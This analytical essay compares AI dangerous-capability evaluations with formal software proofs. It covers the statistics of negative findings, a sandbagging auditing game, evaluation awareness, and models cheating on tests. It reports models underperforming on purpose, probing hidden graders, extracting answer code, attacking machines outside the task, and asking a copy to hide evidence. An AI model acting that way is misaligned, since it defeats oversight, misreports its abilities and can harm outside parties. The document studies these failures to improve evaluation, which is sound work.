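If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is approximately 3/n. Twenty failures in a row are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in seven.

The bound is weaker than it looks if an attacker can make many attempts. After 300 failures, a 1% success rate is still barely plausible. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

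Repeated runs of the same task are also not independent trials. If testers run 30 tasks ten times each, they have 300 results, but a model that cannot do a task will fail it all ten times. If repeats always agree, there are only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

Most importantly, the bound accounts only for random variation on the tasks and with the elicitation that the testers used. Project Zero never got a complete buffer overflow attack from GPT-4 Turbo with Meta's prompt. Thousands more failures would have brought the upper bound on the success rate close to zero, and that bound would have been valid, but only for that prompt. With Naptime, the same model scored 0.71 on one attempt.

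In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a negative finding as a formal hypothesis test. Testers fix a threshold in advance, such as a 5% success rate, and claim that the capability is absent only if a model at or above that threshold would be unlikely to produce the results. The paper reports that several widely cited negative findings lack the statistical power to support the policy claims based on them.

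The *power* of such a test is its chance of supporting the claim when the claim is true. With 20 trials and a 5% threshold, the power is zero, because even if the model fails every trial, the upper bound on its success rate is 13.9%, too high to support the claim. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 failures without a success. But a model with a true success rate of 1%, well below the threshold, has only a 55% chance of failing 59 times in a row.

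Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet contains an example, though not necessarily one that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi examined. One programming task required the model to remove near-duplicate entries from a file, with a threshold of 20% set by Anthropic. The model succeeded in 4 of 30 trials, or 13%, which the card describes as below the threshold but close to it. The 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 28%, and a model with a true rate of exactly 20% would score this low or lower about a quarter of the time. Anthropic did not rely on this task alone. The model also solved only 23% of a set of harder software problems, for which the threshold was 50%.

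Testing for more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing a model on at least one. If a model is right at the threshold for ten capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, that chance is about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by ten, but ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 528 failures for each capability instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi present a method that analyses results as they arrive and stops early when the evidence is strong enough. It needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

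### Margins, easy tests and re-testing

Defenders of evaluations can reply that developers need to know only that a model is well short of danger, not its exact limit. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes this argument with GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote passable paragraphs. GPT-2 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe with any tools or prompts, though it is hard to rule out entirely what later improvements might add. The paper therefore considers such arguments cautious only when developers show a large margin of safety.

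Easy tests, which Anthropic's card calls *rule-out* tests, are one way to show a margin between what a model can do and what would be dangerous. They cover skills that a model would need before it could do the dangerous thing, so a model that fails them is unlikely to be dangerous, though one that passes may still be harmless. Weak elicitation is less of a problem with these tests, because it would have to hide much more of a dangerous model's ability to make it fail. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is harmless, mostly failed the buffer overflow tests even with Naptime's tools and 20 attempts.

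Barnett and Thiergart object that the easier skills may not appear first. A model could acquire them at the same time as the dangerous ability, or so shortly before it that no test is run in between. This is a serious problem for predicting what the next model will do. For a model that already exists, the argument depends only on whether the easier skill is necessary for the dangerous ability, which experts on that danger can often judge.

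A more immediate problem is that models now pass the easy tests. By the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic no longer counted one set of laboratory biology questions as a valid way to rule out dangerous capability, because its models scored too high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a longer virology exercise, where a score below 50% would have ruled out the dangerous level and one above 80% would have indicated it. *Safety Cases* rates the argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities as weak for more capable systems, which will probably have some of those abilities.

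A safety margin is also of little use to outsiders unless they can see it. Stein-Perlman notes that when Anthropic released Claude 4, it reported that the model was below the threshold on the same biology questions, but did not mention that it had previously dismissed those questions. DeepMind disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off its early warning for hacking ability, apparently by solving four of the 12 hardest challenges. The safety margin worked as intended, but DeepMind did not say what score would have counted as dangerous.

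Re-testing can catch what an earlier test missed, if it happens soon enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so the safety margin has to cover changes between tests. Those changes can be large even between versions of the same model. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, and the later one completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. No model, including the earlier version, had completed it before.

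Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, work out how late a warning might come. In their mathematical model, the estimated danger is the most severe thing that any test has caught the AI doing, so it can be too low but never too high. Let d be how far the AI has passed a danger threshold, and r how sensitive the tests are over that range. If r is constant, the probability that every test has missed the crossing is:

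e^(−rd)

With r = 2, tests miss 37% of models half a unit past the threshold and 5% of those one and a half units past it. The units are arbitrary, and nobody knows r for a real set of tests. But weak elicitation would lower r and so delay the warning. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the models' current level and tests of more severe dangers.

The margin may need to grow for newer models. AISI found that they gain more from extra compute than older models do, which widens the gap between a model's score at a fixed budget and what it can achieve with a larger one. A margin that was wide enough for GPT-4 Turbo could be too narrow for a model released in 2026, even if the testers use the same tasks and take the same care.

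## Models that underperform, recognise tests or cheat on them

Weak elicitation is the testers' fault, and better testers can fix it, as Project Zero did with Meta's hacking tests. A model's own behaviour can also make a test unreliable. Its score will be too low if it holds back and hard to interpret if it cheats.

Sandbagging is a particular worry because a deliberate failure can look exactly like a genuine one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), by researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a game that tested whether investigators could tell the two apart.

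### Five models, two of them holding back

A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose five sets of tests: reasoning puzzles, programming, science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. It trained two of the models to underperform, which meant scoring at least 10 percentage points below their real ability on at least one test. The red team could restore the full ability on demand, which proved that the models still had it. The other three models were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer, to see whether investigators would mistake these for signs of deliberate underperformance.

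A blue team of similar size had to identify which models were underperforming, and on which tests. It had the models, their test results, and a weaker model that it knew to be honest. The team was not allowed to train the models during the first 160 person-hours, but it could during the next 80. It received no feedback on its performance between the two phases.

For each model, the blue team gave a credence, meaning the probability it assigned to the model being a sandbagger.

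| Model | What it was | Credence after 160 hours | Credence after 80 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many of the tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on the hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

To win, the team needed a credence of at least 90% for both underperforming models and at most 50% for every harmless one. In the first phase, it got only Oak right. In the second phase, it got Cedar and Maple right but changed its mind about Oak, so it finished with two of the five models right.

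The team's worst mistake was about Cedar, one of the two models that were hiding their abilities. After 160 hours, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", recommending it over three harmless models.

Even the correct answer about Oak was partly luck. The team was more confident that Oak was underperforming on the reasoning puzzles (92%) than on the hacking challenges (75%), but of the two, Oak was underperforming only on the hacking challenges.

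One game with five models cannot show that the methods are worse than guessing. Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, and calling all five harmless would get three right. Because one game is so little evidence, Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate. In an easier trial game, with different models and a red team that made little effort, the investigators caught one of two underperforming models in 40 hours and raised no false alarms.

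The credences are a poor measure of how sure the investigators were. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated them, because the rules rewarded anything above 90% and penalised anything above 50% for a harmless model. Two credences of exactly 49% suggest the same. The advice about Cedar is harder to attribute to the rules, since the winning conditions did not require any advice on deployment.

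### Why the harmless models looked guilty

In the first phase the team relied mostly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. Reading the answers misled them about Yew, a copy of the honest reference model with extra layers that only made it look bigger. They expected a bigger model to do better, and they grew suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. They ended up 95% confident that it was sandbagging, although they also had the same model under another name and knew that one was honest.

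The team also used AI agents to read the answers. One agent noticed that Baobab had answered 49.9% of the science questions correctly and took this as a sign that the model was aiming for a score that looked neither weak nor strong. Baobab was harmless and happened to get about half of the questions right.

Prompts did no better. The investigators tried 16 general instructions, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses. They reasoned that an irrelevant prompt should not help an honest model, so a model whose score jumped would be suspicious. But the harmless models' scores jumped too, often by as much as Cedar's or more.

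One of the team's methods did point to Cedar. It used *probes*, simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, and these gave high readings for Cedar on many of the tests. But the probes also reacted to harmless habits like the double negatives that Baobab overused. The investigators could not establish what the probes were measuring, so they mostly ignored them.

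### Training on one correct answer

In the second phase, the team took a question that a model had struggled with, trained the model on a single correct solution by a stronger model, and tested it again. Cedar's scores rose sharply on several tests, and the team's credence went from 25% to 96%.

The team ran out of time before it could do this for the hacking challenges or train Yew at all. It lowered its credence because training Oak on other tests had not improved Oak's hacking. After the game, when everyone knew which model was which, the researchers trained Oak on one correct hacking solution, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

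Training on a single demonstration from the right test therefore restored the full performance of both underperforming models. This is the most useful result of the game, because a developer could train a model this way before every important test without first finding out whether it is underperforming.

However, the method raises false alarms when it is used to detect sandbagging. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the honest reference model gained 10 on some of the reasoning puzzles. Most of the models reached nearly 100% in tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves in the demonstration. The team also kept the training stage with the largest gain, which would tend to inflate the result for any model, honest or not. Even Oak's gain was a misleading measure of how much it had concealed, since its hidden ability was worth only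 13 points.

These false alarms don't distort an estimate of a model's ability. If training raises the model's score, the higher score is the better guide to what it can do, whatever held it back before. But false alarms do matter to someone who wants to know whether the model is deceptive. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that this is still worth knowing, because a model that sandbags may deceive people in other ways.

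The method also requires training the model, and outside testers often lack the access to do that. It needs a correct solution too, which is difficult to supply for open-ended work such as research and might itself be dangerous if the task is dangerous. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model trained to underperform may be easier to restore than one that holds back for reasons of its own, which might resist the training.

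### How often models hold back

The game tested whether investigators could detect underperformance that the red team had built in, so it doesn't show how often models underperform of their own accord. AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence yet of their doing so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of the report by the law firm CMS.

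In the game, experienced people spent 160 hours examining a sandbagging model and concluded that it was not sandbagging, even though they had been warned that a sandbagger might be present. A finding of "no evidence" of sandbagging is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

Sandbagging may have been harder to detect in the game than in real life, however, because the game's models had been trained when to fail and did not need to work it out. A model that decided to sandbag would probably have to think about when and how, and today's models do much of their thinking in text that people can read. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what people know about sandbagging comes from reading such text. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably could not sandbag undetectably without special training, but they give no strong assurance of this.

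It is uncertain how long this will stay true. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model can choose to behave differently in a test only if it suspects that it is being tested. This suspicion, called *evaluation awareness*, has become very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do.

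A test can still be valid if the model recognises it. If a model recognises a hacking test and still tries as hard as it can, its score is a fair measure of its ability. "Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness", a November 2026 post by cheema, distinguishes awareness from *evaluation invariance*, which is how similarly a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's guidance for Claude permits it to notice a test but asks it to behave the same way regardless.

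There is some evidence that awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic had an investigator examine Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits of its behaviour, and a judge then scored each transcript. On a plain reading of the scale, the model's belief that it was in a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema complains that the wording is unclear and that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The 96% and the 43% come from different tests, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

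A model that believes it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would elsewhere. The usual fear is that it will behave better, much as people do in psychology experiments, a comparison made in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). The opposite seems to have happened in July 2026 when, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in recreated situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. A model may therefore also use the belief that it is in a test as an excuse.

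Testers can at least say when a model's awareness of being tested has made a result uninformative. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, saw so much of this awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### Three time horizons for one model

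In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model cheated so often that METR could not say how capable it was.

METR's measure is the *50% time horizon*, which is like AISI's time horizon for hacking except that the model has to succeed half of the time instead of 80%. METR gives the model software tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day or so, and records how often it completes each one. It then fits a curve to the results. If t is the time that a person needs for a task and h is the model's horizon, the curve has this form:

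chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2. β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, for illustration, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete about 92% of one-hour tasks and 19% of 48-hour tasks.

METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

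The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with these runs.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

The last estimate is about 24 times the first. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

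None of the three ways to handle a cheating run is right. Counting it as a failure ignores the possibility that the model could have done the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with skills it did not use. Excluding cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer, and that METR regards measurements in that range as unstable. If a model passes nearly everything, there are too few failures to show where the curve should turn down, and the estimate can far exceed the length of the longest task. METR treated none of the three figures as a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

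### A test that showed its own failure

Even a reader who knows nothing about the tasks can tell from the figures 11.3, 71 and 270 that the measurement has failed. A proof of an incomplete specification gives no such sign. GNATprove's report on the SSH code, which had two fields swapped, would have looked the same with the fields in the right order.

The problem became visible partly because METR looked for cheating and published all three estimates. If METR had followed its usual rule and published only the first row of the table, readers would have seen a plausible figure close to Claude Opus 4.6's, with a wide interval but nothing to alarm them. Similarly, a person had to review the work of Philipp's coding agents to catch them assuming what they could not prove.

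Sandbagging is harder to expose in this way. A cheating model has to break the rules, and reviewers can find the violation in the record. Cedar's answers looked like those of a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in them. Evaluators are therefore more likely to notice scores that are too high than scores that are too low, even though scores that are too low are the ones that can lead to the release of a dangerous model.

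Detecting cheating still takes work. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it checked in its hacking tests at least sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted to. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked machines outside the task. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often. AISI thinks that how developers train a model strongly affects how often it cheats.

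AISI found these attempts by using a language model to read the record of each run. Because this monitor can miss attempts, AISI treats the counts as lower bounds. Asking the models was unreliable because they did not consistently admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

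AISI also has people review the transcripts for its published results, and it says that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating has gone undetected. It can hardly claim more, because a cheat that nobody noticed would look like a success.

Cheating on a hacking test can itself take hacking skill. AISI once set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A score of zero would have been correct for the task, but it would not have reflected what the model had shown it would attempt.

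### What METR concluded, and who could have stopped it

METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI makes a stronger claim in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), placing all three models in the GPT-5.6 family below "High", the threshold before Critical.

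METR based this judgement on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but neither is a good substitute for the test. OpenAI has an interest in the answer, and the trend shows only what to expect of a typical new model, while people test new models partly to find any that are not typical. The conclusion may well be right, since a model far ahead of its rivals would probably have stood out on the other benchmarks too. But it is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and METR presents it that way.

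OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR also found this partly reassuring, because it argues that if OpenAI can catch and report such behaviour, OpenAI would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might only have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

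That argument works best for models that are bad at hiding things. Transformer counters it with Apollo Research's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol said it was in a test much less often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised tests less often, or it may have recognised them just as often without saying so. OpenAI acknowledges the second possibility in its system card.

METR did the work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR says that both sides understood this review as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. METR could publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal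 oversight that the public can rely on.

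## Whether a proof of the wrong property misleads more than an imperfect test

METR's three conflicting figures showed readers that a measurement had failed, while GNATprove's report on the faulty SSH code looked normal. Cases like these make it tempting to conclude that a proof of the wrong property misleads people more than an imperfect test does. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. People trust a proof more than a passed test.
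2. The proof checker cannot detect an error in the specification.
3. More work on the proof does not reduce that error.
4. Evaluators know how often their tests miss something, and publish it.

If all four premises were true, people would put the most trust in the evidence whose errors are hardest to find. But nobody has tested the premise about trust directly, and the other three have important exceptions.

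### How people read "formally verified"

Carreira, Mendes and colleagues (2021) noted in *Exploring Usable Security to Improve the Impact of Formal Verification* that nobody had studied how formal verification affects people's use of software. The same team then ran two studies of password managers. In the first, *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* (Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes, 2025), they watched ten people use a password manager that marked each formally verifiable feature with a green icon.

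The participants said they trusted a verified password manager more than an unverified one. Six of the ten correctly identified the password generator and the storage as verified, but three thought the whole product was. One explained that the icon appeared in several places. Kobeissi blames verification theatre on developers who do not make the verification boundary clear, and a few icons were enough to mislead these three participants about that boundary.

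A survey of 200 people also found that verification made them more willing to use a password manager. But neither study tests the premise, because both compared verified software with unverified software rather than with software that had passed tests. Carreira and colleagues worried that their explanation of verification had led interviewees to confuse it with security. The survey therefore told people what verification guarantees without explaining what it is, and it is not a mistake to prefer software with guarantees.

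Engineers also view formal verification favourably. In a study at Bosch, *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), 34% of participants said it could "definitely" make a system safer and 37% said "very probably". This view is reasonable, since Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems they searched.

There seems to be no published experiment in which people judged the safety of the same system after seeing either a proof about it or a test it had passed. Nobody seems to have measured how much readers over-interpret AI evaluations, either. There are individual examples of overclaiming from both proofs and tests. The publicity for lean-zip went beyond what its theorems supported, and Meta's researchers drew a broad conclusion about language models from a test that gave the models no room to reason. Murray and van Oorschot's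 observation that non-experts take "proved secure" to mean safe from everything is plausible, but it is expert opinion rather than measurement.

### Can a reader find what the checker cannot?

A proof checker takes the specification as given, so the second premise is true almost by definition. The usual reply is that people can read the specification. A reader of IronFleet's specification, for example, could look for a limit on repeated requests and see that there wasn't one. People who rely on a test suite also assume something about the world, such as that a model that fails the suite's hacking tasks could not break into a real company, but often nobody writes that assumption down.

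In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can judge whether a formal specification guarantees the intended result. They showed 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a formal specification of how the blue team could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue and, if not, whether the specification allowed blue to lose or allowed no plan at all. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

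On average, the participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have got about 50%. The participants leaned towards approval, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that let blue lose. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were particularly prone to overconfidence. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference.

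Most of these participants were beginners who had just learned the notation, and a professional reviewer would have more time and more at stake. But the participants tended to approve bad specifications, which is the mistake that produces false assurance. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers claiming that formal specifications are easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

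Other evidence is more favorable to readers. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied people trained in a related notation, and Siu and colleagues report that they were good at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes translating English into formulas. A trained reader may therefore understand what a specification requires. Noticing what it leaves out is harder, because the reader has to think of the missing requirement without a clause to translate.

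Writing a specification can also reveal mistakes before anyone attempts a proof. Sistany argues that it forces people to state their trust boundaries (which parts of a system rely on which others) earlier than any other stage of a project does. However, if they put a boundary in the wrong place, the proof will confirm the wrong design.

The ability to inspect a proof is therefore an advantage, but a smaller one than defenders of proofs suggest. Testers can make their tests open to inspection too by publishing their tasks and prompts, as Meta did.

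### What a failed proof reveals

More proof work can reduce specification errors. When a specification contradicts correct code, as libcrux's rounding constant did, a complete attempt at the proof should fail. But a programmer can't tell from the failure alone whether the fault lies in the code, the specification or the prover.

Many provers search for a *counterexample*, an input on which the program would violate its specification. Huang, Meyer and Oriol (2026), in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification*, describe a tool that turns counterexamples into tests the programmer can run. In one case, a routine for finding the largest number in a list stopped one step too early. The prover's first counterexample was a list of 11,800 numbers, which the tool reduced to the list 0, 1. On that list the routine returns 0 instead of 1, which makes the mistake obvious.

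Most of the tests generated from 20 programs were useful in this way. A small proportion passed even though the proof had failed. Huang and colleagues explain that in these cases the code usually did what the programmer intended, but the specification was incomplete. This can happen when one routine relies on another whose contract specifies too little. The proof then has to cover results that the real code never produces.

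People find such a gap only because another part of the proof depends on the missing statement, and no other part depended on the order of the SSH key fields. The premise therefore holds for omissions that conflict with nothing else, but not for many other errors.

More attempts with Meta's original prompt would not have revealed GPT-4 Turbo's ability. Someone had to change the set-up, just as someone has to change an incomplete specification.

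Sistany points out that weakening a specification so that a proof succeeds looks like ordinary engineering judgement, whereas releasing software with a known fault is obviously a risk. Sistany recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to security-critical code.

### Known limits and unknown rates

Evaluators often publish the limits of their tests. AISI reports how scores change with the token budget, and METR published all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. These disclosures show that a test can miss a capability, but not how often it does. Measuring that rate requires models known to have the capability, and the two in the sandbagging game were too few for an estimate.

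Developers also vary in how openly they publish the weaknesses of their tests and proofs. Meta learned about its false negatives from another company, and Anthropic once reported a reassuring score on a set of biology questions without mentioning that it had previously dismissed those questions. Some developers of verified software are very open about what could be wrong. Readers can learn more about the limits of seL4's proofs from its list of assumptions than they can learn about a model from a single benchmark score.

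*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers another reason to doubt that evaluators know their own error rates. It examines part of an argument that a model is safe from misuse in hacking, in which several independent claims must all be true. It conjectures that high confidence would be very hard to reach even for the individual claims, especially those about the future, and harder still for the whole argument. If ten independent claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, propose a new method for calculating confidence in a whole argument, but the result still depends on the estimates that go into it.

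### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a way to compare the two kinds of evidence. They were interested in reports that put the risk of a catastrophe, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, at close to zero. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true. What people need to know is P(X):

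P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the real risk is about a thousand times what the report says. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals.

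Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated risk is almost zero, nearly every correction raises it, because it can hardly go any lower. They are replying to the objection that a flawed argument could just as easily overstate the risk. The same correction to a stated risk of 10% would make almost no difference. The formula therefore matters most for arguments that seem to offer near certainty, as proofs do.

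Ord and colleagues also divide the ways an argument can fail. The background theory may be inadequate, the model of the particular situation may be inadequate, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculations. If T, M and C stand for getting each of these right, then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

Mistakes in calculation are common even when lives depend on the result. Studies of hospital drug charts imply that about 1% to 2% of doses are wrong. A machine-checked proof brings P(C), the probability that the calculation is correct, very close to 1. But the specification is part of the model, so checking the proof does not raise P(M | T), the probability that the model is right given that the theory is.

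### A proof and a test with invented numbers

Suppose a company has a valid proof about a program, with a 5% chance that the specification misses something important. If it does, there is a 40% chance of a serious fault. If it does not, the chance is 0.01%. The formula gives:

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.0201

The true risk is therefore about 2%. A reader who forgets that specifications can be wrong believes it is 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of about 200.

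Now suppose that 30% of new AI models have a dangerous capability, and a test detects it 70% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 300 are dangerous, and 90 of those pass along with the 700 that are safe. The risk that a model is dangerous after passing is:

90 / (90 + 700) = 11.4%

A reader who thinks the test detects 90% of dangerous models expects only 30 of them to pass and estimates the risk at 30 / 730, or 4.1%, which is too low by a factor of about 2.8.

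The proof misleads its reader far more when the error is measured as a ratio, but the test misleads more in percentage points. The test's reader is wrong by 7.3 points, compared with only 2.0 for the proof's reader. The tested model is also much more likely to be dangerous than the proved program is to have a serious fault.

Which measure matters depends on the decision. Someone who accepts risks of up to 5% would correctly use the proved program, whose true risk is 2%, but would mistakenly use the tested model because they believe its risk is 4.1%. Someone who accepts risks of only up to 1% would reject the tested model, because even the mistaken figure of 4.1% is too high, but the proof would lead them to accept a program with twice the risk they allow. Proofs are therefore more likely to mislead people who need extremely low risks, and those are the people most likely to ask for a proof.

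The ratio alone is a poor measure of harm. If better proof tools reduced the remaining 0.01% to 0.0001%, the program would be very slightly safer, but the ratio would rise from 200 to 20,000.

### When the comparison reverses

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | True risk | Believed risk | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof**, as above | 2.0% | 0.01% | 201 | 2.0 |
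| Specification misses something 20% of the time | 8.0% | 0.01% | 801 | 8.0 |
| Even with a good specification, the risk is 2%, and the reader knows it | 3.9% | 2.0% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Reader expects a third of the true rate of specification errors | 2.0% | 0.7% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| **Test**, as above | 11.4% | 4.1% | 2.8 | 7.3 |
| Only 5% of models are dangerous | 1.6% | 0.5% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Reader thinks the test never misses | 11.4% | 0% | No limit | 11.4 |

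If the specification misses something important more than about 18% of the time, the proof misleads by more percentage points than the original test. Above about 28%, the proof also leaves more risk than the test. Such rates are high for experts' specifications of critical software, but perhaps not for specifications that AI models write for themselves. In the *SWE-PROOF* experiments, a stronger model rejected most of the model-written specifications it audited, though not every rejected specification would lead to a serious fault.

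The proof also does worse on every measure if dangerous models are rare. When only 5% are dangerous, most models that pass are safe no matter how good the test is, so a mistake about its detection rate matters less.

If a program with a good specification still carries a known risk of 2%, perhaps from unproved code, the proof misleads less than the test even when the two are compared by ratio. A project that draws attention to its verification boundary therefore also limits how much a specification error can mislead people.

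The original comparison was unfair because the proof's reader made no allowance for specification errors, while the test's reader allowed for missed models but thought the rate was 10% instead of 30%, a third of the true figure. If the proof's reader also expects a third of the true rate of specification errors, the factor of 200 shrinks to 3.0, almost the same as the test's 2.8. If the test's reader instead makes no allowance for missed models, the test's ratio has no limit, because the believed risk is zero.

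So the enormous ratio comes from an assumption about readers, not from proofs themselves. It is realistic only if people forget that a specification can be wrong while remembering that tests miss things. This premise about trust has the least evidence behind it.

### Systems that may be perfect

A company can use both proof and testing. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how the two can support each other when a system has two parts. Its example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either a complex computer system with about 100,000 lines of code or a much simpler system of fixed wiring can shut down the reactor in an emergency. The reactor is in danger only if both fail to act.

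Engineers can test the complex part under realistic conditions to estimate p₁, the probability that it fails in a randomly chosen emergency. The simple part might be *possibly perfect*, meaning that it may contain no fault that would ever make it fail dangerously. Let p₂ be the probability that it is *not* perfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect simple part fails whenever the complex part does. Then:

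P(both fail) ≤ p₁ × p₂

Engineers usually cannot multiply failure probabilities like this, because an emergency that is difficult for one part is likely to be difficult for the other. Perfection avoids this problem because whether the simple part contains a fault does not vary from one emergency to the next. For someone who already knows p₁, learning whether the simple part has a fault gives no further information about whether the complex part will fail this time.

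Littlewood and Rushby chose the word "perfect" over "correct" because a correct program only has to meet its specification, which may be flawed. A valid proof is therefore only evidence that p₂, the probability that the program is imperfect, is small, and it needs support from other evidence that the specification captures the safety requirement.

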